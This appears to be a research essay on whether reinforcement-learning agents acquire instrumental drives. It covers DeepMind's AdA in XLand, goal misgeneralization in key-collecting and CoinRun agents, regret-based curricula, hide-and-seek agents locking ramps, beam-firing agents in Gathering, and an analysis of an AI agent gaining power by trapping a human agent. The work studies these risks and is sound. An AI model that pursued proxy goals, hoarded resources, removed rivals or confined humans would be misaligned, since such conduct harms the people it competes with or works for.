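*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest early experiment of this kind, in which DeepMind trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) in a simulated three-dimensional world named XLand. AdA sees XLand's hilly landscapes from a first-person view and can move around them and lift, carry and push simple objects. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and AdA earns reward for every moment the goal is met and for nothing else.

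Most of the variety comes from *production rules* that transform objects, like those in the grid worlds of Nikulin and colleagues. By combining goals and rules, XLand can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the designers sampled 25 billion of them for the main single-player agent. They hid some or all of the rules from AdA, so it often had to experiment to find out which objects to combine. AdA had one to six attempts, called trials, at each training task, and each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every trial, but AdA's memory carried over to the next.

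In one test task, AdA has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. With only one or two trials, AdA tries combinations and reaches either the solution or a dead end. With more trials, it goes directly to the right objects and then finds quicker routes. Additional trials improved its results on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks.

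Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 handwritten tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls. Both AdA and the players did better with more trials, and AdA improved at least as quickly as the players on most tasks, though lag may have lowered the players' scores. The players solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to push two others together, a situation that hardly ever occurs in XLand's training tasks.

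### How the choice of tasks made information valuable

A program chose AdA's training tasks from the 25 billion available. It estimated how much AdA could still learn from each task it considered, kept the 1,000 most promising in an archive, and trained AdA only on those. It based this estimate on errors in AdA's predictions of its own future reward during the last trial. Bauer and colleagues ignored errors in earlier trials because an agent that is still exploring will naturally make them. In tests on smaller agents, choosing tasks this way worked much better than drawing them at random.

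As AdA improved, the curriculum selected tasks with more rules, though it had no explicit instruction to do so. These tasks required more trial and error, which made experimenting more valuable as training went on. AdA's habit of experimenting was therefore partly a response to tasks the curriculum chose because AdA had not yet mastered them.

Bauer and colleagues also trained agents of two sizes on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. For both sizes, the larger pool led to higher scores on new tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger network. When every task took place in a single empty room, enlarging the network beyond a certain point made the results worse, whereas networks trained on thousands of different landscapes continued to improve well past that size. The agents in this comparison had first learned from different teacher networks, so the landscapes may not explain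 the whole difference. These results measure how well agents adapt, not how strongly they seek information when it is of no use.

Five smaller versions of AdA, trained from different random weights, achieved very similar scores. This suggests the results don't depend on a lucky run. But agents can earn the same score while behaving differently, so similar scores are weaker evidence of convergence than the behavioural comparison by Mikulik and colleagues.

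Nikulin and colleagues built open grid worlds modeled on XLand, in which a task can have up to eighteen production rules. They limited the number of steps so that an agent could not solve every trial by brute force without using its memory. They made memory useful on purpose, so an agent that learns to experiment and remember on these tasks has learned what they intended.

### Survival, resources and open options in XLand

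AdA's behaviour provides no evidence about self-preservation, because nothing in XLand threatened its survival. Each trial lasted a fixed time regardless of what AdA did, so it could not die, run down a battery or be switched off, and training could not teach it to avoid these things. Rewards in XLand are never negative, so if a rule had let AdA end a trial early, continuing would usually have been worthwhile, and training might well have taught it to avoid triggering that rule.

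The tasks gave AdA little reason to accumulate resources either. Everything it had gathered or built disappeared at the end of a trial, so it could carry forward only the information in its memory. Slot machines and most other meta-RL tasks share this feature, which helps explain why information-seeking is the tendency that appears in them. If objects had carried over, an agent might have spent early trials stockpiling them. A two-player version of AdA trained partly on games in which both players had the same goal. In those games, it had no reason to seize objects before the other player could, as an agent might in a competitive game.

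XLand rewarded keeping options open to a limited extent. Its generator added dead-end rules, which can spoil a task for the rest of the trial, as the decoys in the grid worlds do. Bauer and colleagues say they added these rules to discourage agents from triggering every rule they could find. In the theorems on power-seeking, large differences in power come from moves that an agent cannot quickly undo, and dead-end rules create such moves.

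But the reset at the end of a trial undoes them all. Suppose two pairs of objects look equally promising, but combining one pair makes the cube and combining the other ruins the ingredients. An agent with one trial has an even chance of success, while an agent with eight can pick a pair at random, lose at most one trial, and succeed in 7.5 on average. Refusing to combine anything would preserve every option but earn no reward. Training on these tasks therefore favours agents that are careful with objects whose uses they already know, but are willing to sacrifice them to learn something. This is much narrower than a general preference for keeping options open, and very different from the caution that would make sense without resets.

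### Does the search for information stop when it no longer pays?

AdA's training makes a partial test possible because the agent can observe how many trials it has left, so it could explore more when there are many. In the slot-machine example, an agent that gives up reward for information averages 0.4 in the first of ten rounds, compared with 0.5 in a single round. If AdA also scored lower in its first trial when it had many trials than when it had only one, that would be a sign that it was giving up reward to learn something.

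Bauer and colleagues found that, across the 1,000 test tasks, AdA scored almost the same in the first trial whether it had one trial or eight. They offer two explanations. The first is that this may be the best policy in XLand, where an agent often has to search for a solution before it can get any reward, so exploring and trying to succeed are the same activity. In one of the hand-written tasks, for example, the goal object is behind one of two doors and the agent has time to reach only one. Whichever door it picks, it has an even chance of reward and learns where the object is. The second explanation is a flaw in the training: AdA learned from the rewards in every trial and discounted later ones, which may have made it too short-sighted to give up reward early on.

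Another comparison is more relevant to whether AdA learned a drive to gather information. Bauer and colleagues trained a second agent only on single-trial tasks, where it had no later trial in which to use what it learned. If practice with repeated trials had given AdA a habit of gathering information for later, and that habit lowered its score when there was only one trial, AdA should have done worse than this agent on single-trial tasks. It did equally well. However, AdA's training also included single trials, so the situation was familiar to it, and the comparison could not detect a habit that left scores unchanged.

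The most revealing evidence comes from an experiment in which a more expert agent controlled AdA's body for the first trial while AdA received the usual observations. AdA then took over with its weights unchanged, though it had never trained on demonstrations of this kind. In tasks that required at most two rules, AdA normally began by trying out different objects, but after a demonstration it usually triggered the right rule immediately. In tasks that required three or more, it tended to remember only some of the rules and kept exploring after the demonstration.

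AdA explored when it lacked information and mostly stopped when somebody supplied it, even in an unfamiliar way, as one would expect if its exploration were instrumental. The researchers described this behaviour but did not count how often AdA tried unnecessary combinations. The test also covered only information that AdA already had. An agent might pass it and still investigate a new object that could not help with its goal.

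Two of the hand-written tasks come closer to testing that. In "Don't act", the goal is already met at the start, and AdA earns reward as long as it touches neither object, because touching an object destroys it. In "Don't peek", looking at an object destroys it, so the best policy is to stare at the sky. An agent driven to investigate would do badly at both. The published results for these tasks are total rewards in the last trial, so a low score could reflect either curiosity or clumsiness. A better test would count how often AdA deliberately approached the objects in later trials, after it had discovered that touching or looking at them destroys them.

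AdA showed signs of one tendency that persisted where it brought no benefit, but it was unrelated to gathering information. Two navigation tasks shared a layout, with a black cube to the left and a yellow cube to the right. AdA scored lower when it had to find the yellow cube in few trials. Without a demonstration, it tended to head for the black cube, which was a dead end. Bauer and colleagues suspect that training had given AdA a preference for either black cubes or objects on the left, but the tasks change colour and side together, so the results can't show which. Neither preference would help with a wide range of goals, and a single demonstration by a human player was enough to send AdA to the yellow cube in the next trial.

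## Game agents that went on collecting keys they did not need

A liking for keys, fuel or money would serve many different goals, unlike a liking for black cubes. If training can make an agent pursue one of these useful means for its own sake, the result is a learned drive that matches one of the predicted convergent goals. There is an argument that broad training encourages this.

### How a means could become a goal

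Ngo and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a network is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward during training. Suppose the delivery robot trains on a thousand kinds of errand. Turning left at the door leads to reward in forty of them and wastes time in the rest, so on balance training discourages it. Picking up a spare battery first leads to more reward in nine hundred of them, so training repeatedly encourages it. Ngo and colleagues accept that a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental correlations, but they expect some to remain, such as the one between acquiring resources and reward, because so many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources. They compare this with the human desire for social approval, which evolved because it correlated with reproductive success.

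The correlation does not have to be perfect, because a network could learn to pursue batteries with a few exceptions for the errands where they are useless. Ngo and colleagues add that it is no coincidence that resources are also convergent instrumental goals, since whatever helps with most training tasks will probably help after training for much the same reasons.

A means can also become part of the reward itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an assistant that infers what Alice wants from her choices. If Alice takes vegetables instead of ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables more, or she may be eating them for a further end such as health. Common methods of learning a reward from human choices do not distinguish these motives, so they can reward the means. The paper constructs a simple environment in which this leads to highly undesirable outcomes. The game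 experiments below test the argument by Ngo and colleagues more strictly, because the games' rewards were correct and given only for the end.

### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the clearest small case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted a game from Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated arcade-like games. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. Each key it reaches goes into an inventory shown in the top right corner of the screen. If it reaches a chest with a key in the inventory, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, but none for collecting keys.

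The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With four keys and eight chests, an agent needs all four keys to open as many chests as it can. With eight keys and four chests, it needs only half the keys.

In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it was distracted by the keys displayed in its inventory and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Training runs with different random seeds consistently produced this behaviour.

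This behavior meets most of the conditions for a learned drive. The agent had never seen key-rich levels in training, it still moved around the maze competently, and the extra keys could not increase its reward. The detours did reduce its discounted reward, though often only slightly. With the discount factor of 0.999 that the researchers used, a 100-step detour reduces the present value of the next chest by about a tenth. But an agent that gets stuck on its inventory loses the reward from all the remaining chests.

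Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because they are a denser signal than chests. Early in training, an agent wandering through the maze finds keys fairly often, but it earns a reward only if it then reaches a chest with a key in hand. An agent that treats a key as progress has something to aim for much earlier. Limited agents did better with proxies in the simulated evolution of rewards for the same reason. The proxy worked well as long as chests were plentiful, because each key could open one chest and a chest was never far away, so the agent could concentrate on looking for keys.

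The inventory mistake is a reason for caution about the word "goal". An agent that aimed to accumulate keys would gain nothing by chasing keys it already owned, so the mistake looks more like a learned response to the sight of a key. The tendency still persisted where it no longer increased the agent's reward, but it is weaker evidence that the network had come to value accumulation.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that gathered more shields than it needed. The agent moves around a grid, earns reward by eating apples, and can pick up shields against monsters. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps and another on episodes of 200 steps. In the short episodes,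 monsters nearly always remained, so an agent that always preferred shields did about as well as one that preferred them only when in danger.

Shah and colleagues then ran both agents for 200 steps. The agent from the short episodes collected more shields and ate fewer apples than the other agent, though it did turn to apples to some extent. It had eaten apples in training and had never earned a reward for a shield, so its experience contained the information it needed to tell the two goals apart. The cause was the episode length, a constant that does not depend on how many different grids the agent sees.

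### More levels, and levels of another kind

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels, in games that other researchers had designed to make agents generalise. Because these levels were already varied in the ordinary sense, the team asked what sort of variety would prevent the error. They used CoinRun, where the agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for the coin and none for anything else.

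In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and higher percentages reduced it further.

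The 100,000 levels had different platforms, gaps and enemies, but running to the end earned the full reward in all of them. Another million levels like these would therefore have left both goals in Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goal set. A level with the coin halfway along rules out the goal of reaching the end, because an agent that runs past the coin gets nothing. Only variation that separates the proxy from the reward can rule out the proxy as the agent's goal, and even a highly varied training set can contain none.

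Langosco and colleagues list diverse training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization. An agent trained on only a few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves, and it fails in a new level. Training on more levels of the same kind makes an agent competent enough to pursue the wrong goal well.

Two goals can also be separated to different degrees. In a maze game, researchers always put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. To their surprise, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This may be because cheese two squares from the corner hardly separates the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. An agent that heads for the corner will pass close to the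 cheese anyway and lose only a few steps.

When no training level separates two goals, nobody can predict from the rewards alone which one an agent will pursue, because that depends on the network's own biases. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour counted for more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite bias in their own mazes. They trained agents to reach one object of a particular colour and shape, then let them choose between pairs of objects, many of them new. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour, and crosses attracted them most.

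Different parts of a single network can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent had a *critic*, a part of the network that predicts future reward and helps to train the policy. The critic predicted the most reward next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then built levels in which the agent could pass through that wall. If the policy had learned the same proxy as the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall. It ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward.

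### How many separating levels an agent needs

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this distinction precisely, given a true goal and a proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible performance on the true goal by more than a chosen margin.

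Training never finds a perfect policy, so the researchers assume it stops at one whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a small amount ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no greater than ε, this policy is acceptable and training may stop there. The theorem shows that this can happen, but whether it does depends on which of the acceptable policies the network tends to learn.

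This result depends on the share of distinguishing levels, not the total number of levels. A thousand distinguishing levels make up 1 per cent of a training set of 100,000. Adding 900,000 ordinary levels reduces that share to 0.1 per cent, so the incentive to learn the true goal falls to a tenth of what it was. Enlarging a training set with only ordinary levels can therefore make this error more likely.

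Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in three small maze games. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, which is the proxy. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in an ordinary level and 10 keys and 3 chests in a distinguishing one. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

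When the training program drew levels at random, agents in the corner and keys games kept pursuing the proxy unless about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, 1 per cent was enough, so the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. In the keys game, the agents that did poorly on key-rich levels also carried more keys, as one would expect if they were collecting keys instead of opening chests.

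The error is also more common when the proxy is more conspicuous. The mouse receives its view of the maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. In the main version of the dish game, six identical grids marked the dish and one marked the cheese. When only one grid marked the dish, even agents that trained on randomly drawn levels were fairly resistant to the error. Longer training also helped a little. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, the dish error gradually went away as training continued past 200 million steps, but when such levels were rarer, it persisted even after 1.5 billion.

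### Choosing levels by regret

If separating levels are rare, a training program can look for them. It does not know what the proxy is, but it can look for levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The *regret* of a policy in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy achieves. *Minimax regret* training aims for the policy whose largest regret, over all possible levels, is as small as possible. Suppose a perfect mouse would get a return of 1 in every level, and compare two imperfect ones:

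| Policy | Cheese in the corner (999 levels in 1,000) | Cheese elsewhere (1 level in 1,000) | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, a little clumsily | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training favors the mouse that goes to the corner, while minimax regret favors the one that goes to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent can see which level it is in, and its largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, then its return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels, including one made only of distinguishing levels.

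Real training programs only approximate this. The simpler of the two methods tested stores levels on which the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them. The more advanced method also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall, to produce similar ones. Both require the best possible return in a level, which in practice can be estimated as the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the true maximum with a solver written for each game.

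In the corner game, every version prevented the error once 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, whereas random sampling needed 10 per cent. The best combination, edited levels plus the solver, prevented it in all three games at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000. If there were no distinguishing levels, these methods had nothing to find unless the random changes could create some.

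The practical estimate worked poorly in the keys game, where the advanced method did worse than random sampling. Chests are scarce in a key-rich level, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by luck. Its best past result is therefore low, and its present result is almost as good, so the estimate of how much it has left to learn is small. The method was least reliable in this game, the only one of the three whose proxy is a useful means. The solver avoids the problem by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests, but most real tasks have no such solver.

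Choosing training levels where the agent scores badly does not work, because it favours levels that cannot be solved. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner game, the program filled about 80 per cent of its store with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Agents trained this way did badly even on ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because no agent can do better in an impossible maze, so the regret there is zero.

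A further difficulty arises when agents cannot see everything about their task, as in most meta-RL. In a single trial of the two-door task in XLand, any policy picks the wrong door half the time. Its expected regret, compared with an agent that knows the answer, is therefore 0.5, and training cannot reduce it. If a habit of collecting useless keys led to a regret of 0.1 in some other level, the largest regret would still be 0.5. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stall because the program keeps choosing levels where the agent cannot improve. The paper's refinement lets the agent continue to improve on the remaining levels.

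AdA's curriculum also chose tasks by how much AdA seemed to have left to learn from them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one had studied whether choosing levels for their learnability, or for their diversity, protects against goal misgeneralization. They expect either approach to help to the extent that it selects distinguishing levels. All these methods assume that the reward is correct in unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake.

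### Would broader training remove the drive?

Thorstad expects systems to misgeneralize less often and less badly as they become more capable and encounter a broader range of environments, much as people do. A simple game agent may come to value keys for their own sake, but Thorstad thinks this is unlikely in a system that has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge. When asked about the strategy of collecting keys and leaving the chests shut, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, called it "inefficient and suboptimal".

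The model's answer is evidence that it can tell a means from an end when someone describes the game to it. The maze agent didn't have that knowledge, and nobody could tell it that only chests counted, so Thorstad is right that it is a poor stand-in for a language model. But a model can know that a behaviour is pointless and still tend towards it. The argument by Ngo and colleagues is about what an agent does after training has rewarded it for gathering things across many tasks, and questioning a model that hasn't had such training cannot settle that.

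The game experiments support Thorstad on breadth only if the additional environments include enough where the error lowers the agent's reward. Broad training would probably meet this condition for accidental proxies without anyone planning it. In a thousand different games the goal will not always be on the right, so an agent that always ran right would do badly in most of them.

Training across many environments could strengthen a preference for gathering supplies, even though it removes a preference for the right-hand wall. An agent may need keys in one game, fuel in the next and money in a third, and in each game it has to gather supplies before it can earn the reward. Surplus supplies are seldom harmful, so having more of them goes along with doing well in most training tasks.

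A rough calculation suggests how weak the incentive to stop gathering unneeded supplies might be. In CoinRun with 2 per cent of coins in random places, an agent that missed all of those coins would lose 2 per cent of its total reward. Now suppose an agent trains on 1,000 games with equal rewards, and that in ten of them extra supplies are useless and gathering them wastes 5 per cent of the reward. An agent that always gathers them loses 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of its total reward, one-fortieth of the CoinRun loss. The dish experiments show that the size of the loss is not the only factor, but training can easily fail to correct a behaviour that loses so little reward.

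Thorstad could answer that gathering usually has a downside, because it takes time and many tasks have deadlines, budgets or limited storage. An agent trained on plenty of these tasks would have a reason to learn how much is enough, just as agents trained on randomly sampled levels learned to handle key-rich levels properly once such levels made up a tenth of their training. Designers can also add tasks that start with more supplies than an agent could use. The argument from useful means therefore implies that whether broad training produces hoarders depends on how often surplus hurts performance in training, which cannot be inferred from the number of tasks.

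The evidence does not yet show which of the two views is correct. Each of these experiments trained agents on many levels of a single game, with one or two kinds of useful object. A direct test would have to train one agent on many games with different resources, then measure how much it gathers in a new game where it already has enough.

Adding the corrective tasks late may not be enough either. Brown and Young trained 96 agents in two stages, to reach one object and then another, and compared their later choices with those of agents trained on only one object. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for colours and shapes that played no part in it. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about what was new in the second object. Reversing the order of the stages could then change the agent's final preferences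 considerably.

The objects in these mazes were goals rather than means to a goal, so the experiment does not show that a preference for keys would last in the same way. But training did not correct the old preferences for a similar reason. Each maze in those two stages contained only the current goal object, so an agent in its second stage never lost reward by going to the wrong one.

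## Hide-and-seek and other games in which agents compete for objects

In the game of keys and chests, the agent had no rivals for the keys. When two agents want the same key, the one that takes it also keeps it from the other. Competition can therefore give an agent a reason to control an object it has no use for itself, a reason a lone agent doesn't have, however varied its environments.

### Locking away the ramps

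*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simple physical world with boxes and ramps, and a generator creates new rooms and walls for each episode. The hiders get +1 at every step when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents can move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each episode begins with a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward.

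Nothing in the reward concerned objects, as OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* points out. Agents nevertheless learned to use them, because each team's new strategy gave the other team a reason to find an answer:

| Strategy | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place | After about 25 million episodes |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | Another 75 million episodes later |
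| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | Another 10 million episodes later |
| Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and "surf" it to the fort | Another 270 million episodes later |
| Hiders lock all the boxes in advance, so that none can be surfed | Last |

The hiders had no use for the ramps and locked them only to keep the seekers from using them. This helped the hiders as much as gaining something themselves, because one team's loss in this game is the other's gain. In variants of the game, hiders also built forts around food and trapped the seekers in a corner.

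When Baker and colleagues kept both teams but randomized the game less, the number of stages fell from six to as few as two. They also trained agents in varied surroundings without opponents or the hide-and-seek reward, giving them a bonus for reaching states they had rarely visited. These agents moved boxes around with no apparent purpose. Because both the reward and the opponents changed, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of rivalry. Still, the two results together suggest that competition gave agents a reason to control objects, and that variation helped them discover how.

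Batch size, the amount of experience in each training update, also mattered. In the runs with the two smallest batch sizes that OpenAI mentions, hiders never reached the stage of locking the ramps within the available episodes.

Baker and colleagues then gave the trained agents five new tasks, let them continue learning, and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained with the novelty bonus. Hide-and-seek training gave a slight advantage on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking several boxes in the right order, and moving boxes to marked positions. It gave no advantage on remembering how many objects had gone each way or on building a shelter around a cylinder. The shelter result is surprising because the hiders had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. OpenAI suspects that the agents' skills were too entangled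 with the original game to adapt quickly.

These tests measure skill. Each new task had its own reward, and the agents' weights changed as they learned it, so we can't infer from the results whether the hiders had come to value locked objects for their own sake.

### When it pays to remove a rival

Hiders and seekers have opposite goals, but agents can also compete because they want the same thing. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies this in a game called Gathering. Each of two players gets one point per apple collected, and each apple grows back after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other player from the game for a while, which earns no points but leaves all the apples to the player who fired.

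The DeepMind researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out of the game after being hit, then trained agents for 40 million steps under each setting. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Far-sighted agents were also more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. But when apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, even these agents did not learn to attack.

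Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving opponent is harder than picking apples. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching prey together. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in that game, because hunting together was the harder skill. In both games, these agents were better at the difficult strategy that the game rewarded.

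Scarcity is a setting of the environment, so anyone who trains an agent across many environments also decides how often aggression benefits the attacker. If an orchard grows one apple every five steps and two players share the crop equally, each gets three apples in 30 steps. If one player instead spends the first five steps removing the other for the remaining 25, the attacker gets all five apples that grow in that time. In a rich orchard, each player picks an apple every two steps whether or not the other is there, which makes 15 apples in 30 steps. Spending five steps on an attack there loses the attacker 2.5 apples. The table gives the attacker's average for two mixtures of orchards, ignoring the possibility that the rival shoots back.

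| Policy | Scarce orchard | Rich orchard | Half of orchards scarce | Nine in ten scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attack | 3 | 15 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Always attack | 5 | 12.5 | 8.75 | 5.75 |
| Attack only when apples are scarce | 5 | 15 | 10 | 6 |

An agent that had to either always attack or never attack should always attack if apples were scarce in more than five-ninths of the orchards. An agent that can see how many apples there are does best to attack only when they are scarce, but it can learn this only if rich orchards, like the key-rich levels, are common enough. Compared with always attacking, holding back in rich orchards gains it 1.25 apples when half the orchards are rich and only 0.25 when one in ten is.

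The payoff from an attack depends on what the rival has learned as well as on the designer's choices. When Leibo and colleagues let agents learn from a larger store of past experience, aggression in Gathering fell. They explain that the extra experience helped players avoid the beam more than it helped them aim it.

### Conflict between agents with unrelated goals

Two agents might compete even if neither cares about what the other wants. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied this in *Instrumental convergence* (2022) by extending Turner and colleagues' measure of power to two agents, H and A, which stand for a human and a powerful AI. Each agent gets a random reward function. H first learns the best policy for its own rewards, before A has learned anything. A then learns the best response to H's fixed policy. An agent's power in a given arrangement of the two is again its average future reward,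 now over many such pairs of reward functions.

If the two agents always had the same rewards, they would have the same power in every arrangement. Harris and Suo were more interested in independent rewards, where you can't infer one agent's goals from the other's. They calculated both agents' power for every arrangement in a maze with 31 open cells, then measured the correlation. A negative correlation means that arrangements that give A more power tend to give H less.

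| | Agents can pass through each other | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases. When the agents could no longer share a cell, the conflict became milder for short-sighted agents, because both lost power by standing next to each other, so both had a reason to keep apart. The conflict became worse for far-sighted agents. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner, and A had the most power when H was in that corridor and A was close enough to block the exit. This advantage appeared rather abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

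Trapping H is a convergent instrumental goal in this maze because it is useful for many of the goals A might have. A has no goal of confining H for its own sake.

But the goals are more related than they sound. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so A changes the rewards available to H whenever it moves. The agents are therefore trying to bring about different arrangements of the same two bodies, and only one arrangement can exist at a time. If each agent's reward depended only on its own location and the agents could pass through each other, A's position would not affect H, and there would be no conflict. H also cannot respond to A, whereas the seekers in hide-and-seek found a way around the locked ramps. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as a set of examples rather than a systematic study. Their result is a good reason to expect conflict where agents' goals depend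 on the same limited things, but a weak reason to expect it between any two agents with different goals.

### Recent training across generated worlds

Multi-agent training in 2025 and 2026 has used far more varied worlds than Gathering, but has produced little clear evidence of hoarding or control. In *Multi-Agent Craftax*, Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) trained agents together in a survival game where they gather materials, make tools and fight monsters in generated worlds. When each agent had a separate reward, agents collected food, water and stone at lower rates as more agents were added. The researchers attribute this partly to competition, but do not report that any agent hoarded supplies or kept others away from them.

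The reward gave agents little direct reason to hoard because it counted each achievement, such as collecting stone, only once per episode. The agents also played poorly, earning less than 15 per cent of the available reward. In a cooperative version, where one agent had to supply the others with food and water, most of the trained agents died of hunger and thirst. Staying supplied would have helped in every world, but the harm from running out comes many steps after the decision that causes it. When Al Omari and colleagues added a small reward for each unit of food or water gained and an equal penalty for each unit lost, the agents did noticeably better. As with the evolved rewards, directly rewarding a useful step helped agents that could not yet connect it with the final goal. The game limits how much food and water an agent can carry, so the extra reward could not cause endless gathering.

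In Neural MMO, a larger game, 128 agents compete for resources on generated maps. According to *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agents need food and water to survive, and can fight, collect equipment and trade on a market. The competition judged entrants by how many assigned tasks their agents completed. Agents could score well by foraging efficiently or by driving everyone else away from the food, and some tasks required them to acquire items or defeat others.

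Agents can accumulate resources without rivals that learn. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes agents rewarded for their control over the environment. In Crafter, a simpler relative of Craftax, they gathered materials, made tools, built shelters and killed or avoided monsters. But control was the goal of this training, so the results cannot show that agents would come to value control because it had helped them get something else.

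The most varied competition for a shared resource involves language models whose weights do not change during the game. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), teams of five pick apples in an orchard where picked apples grow back only while others remain nearby. The colours and ripeness of the apples affect their value and how fast they grow back, and more than 60 million sets of rules are possible. Each team played five rounds under the same hidden rules, and the models could carry notes from one round to the next. All eight models stripped the orchard in every round when they played with copies of themselves.

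Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive much longer than the other models did because its agents waited for apples to grow back. But from the third round on, the agents concluded in most of their notes that waiting didn't help, since the other agents took the apples anyway. In a team of five different models, Claude stopped holding back altogether, writing in one note, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The orchard ran out as quickly as it did for the less patient models.

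This is depletion rather than control. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a few agents capturing most of a resource and many agents together demanding more than is available. Claude's restraint disappeared when it was no longer beneficial, which suggests that both the restraint and the haste were instrumental. The experiment used only three sets of rules per model, so it covers very little of the possible variety. Guo and colleagues leave training agents on these worlds to future work.

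### Would the agents still fight in a world of plenty?

None of these experiments shows that agents seized or guarded objects where doing so brought no reward. Leibo and colleagues came close to testing this. To measure how the players' interests conflicted, they matched agents trained where apples were scarce against agents trained where apples were plentiful, at every level of abundance. Some of the aggressive agents therefore played where there were more apples than anyone could collect. If those agents had kept firing at the same rate, this would have been good evidence of a learned drive.

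The researchers reported only the points from these matches, not how often the agents fired. A low score in a rich orchard could mean that an agent wasted time attacking or was bad at picking apples. Each agent had also trained at a single level of abundance, so a habit of attacking would be weak evidence about agents that had experienced both scarcity and plenty. A better experiment would be to train one agent across the whole range of orchards in the table, with rich orchards common in some runs and rare in others, then fix its weights and count its attacks where apples are unlimited.

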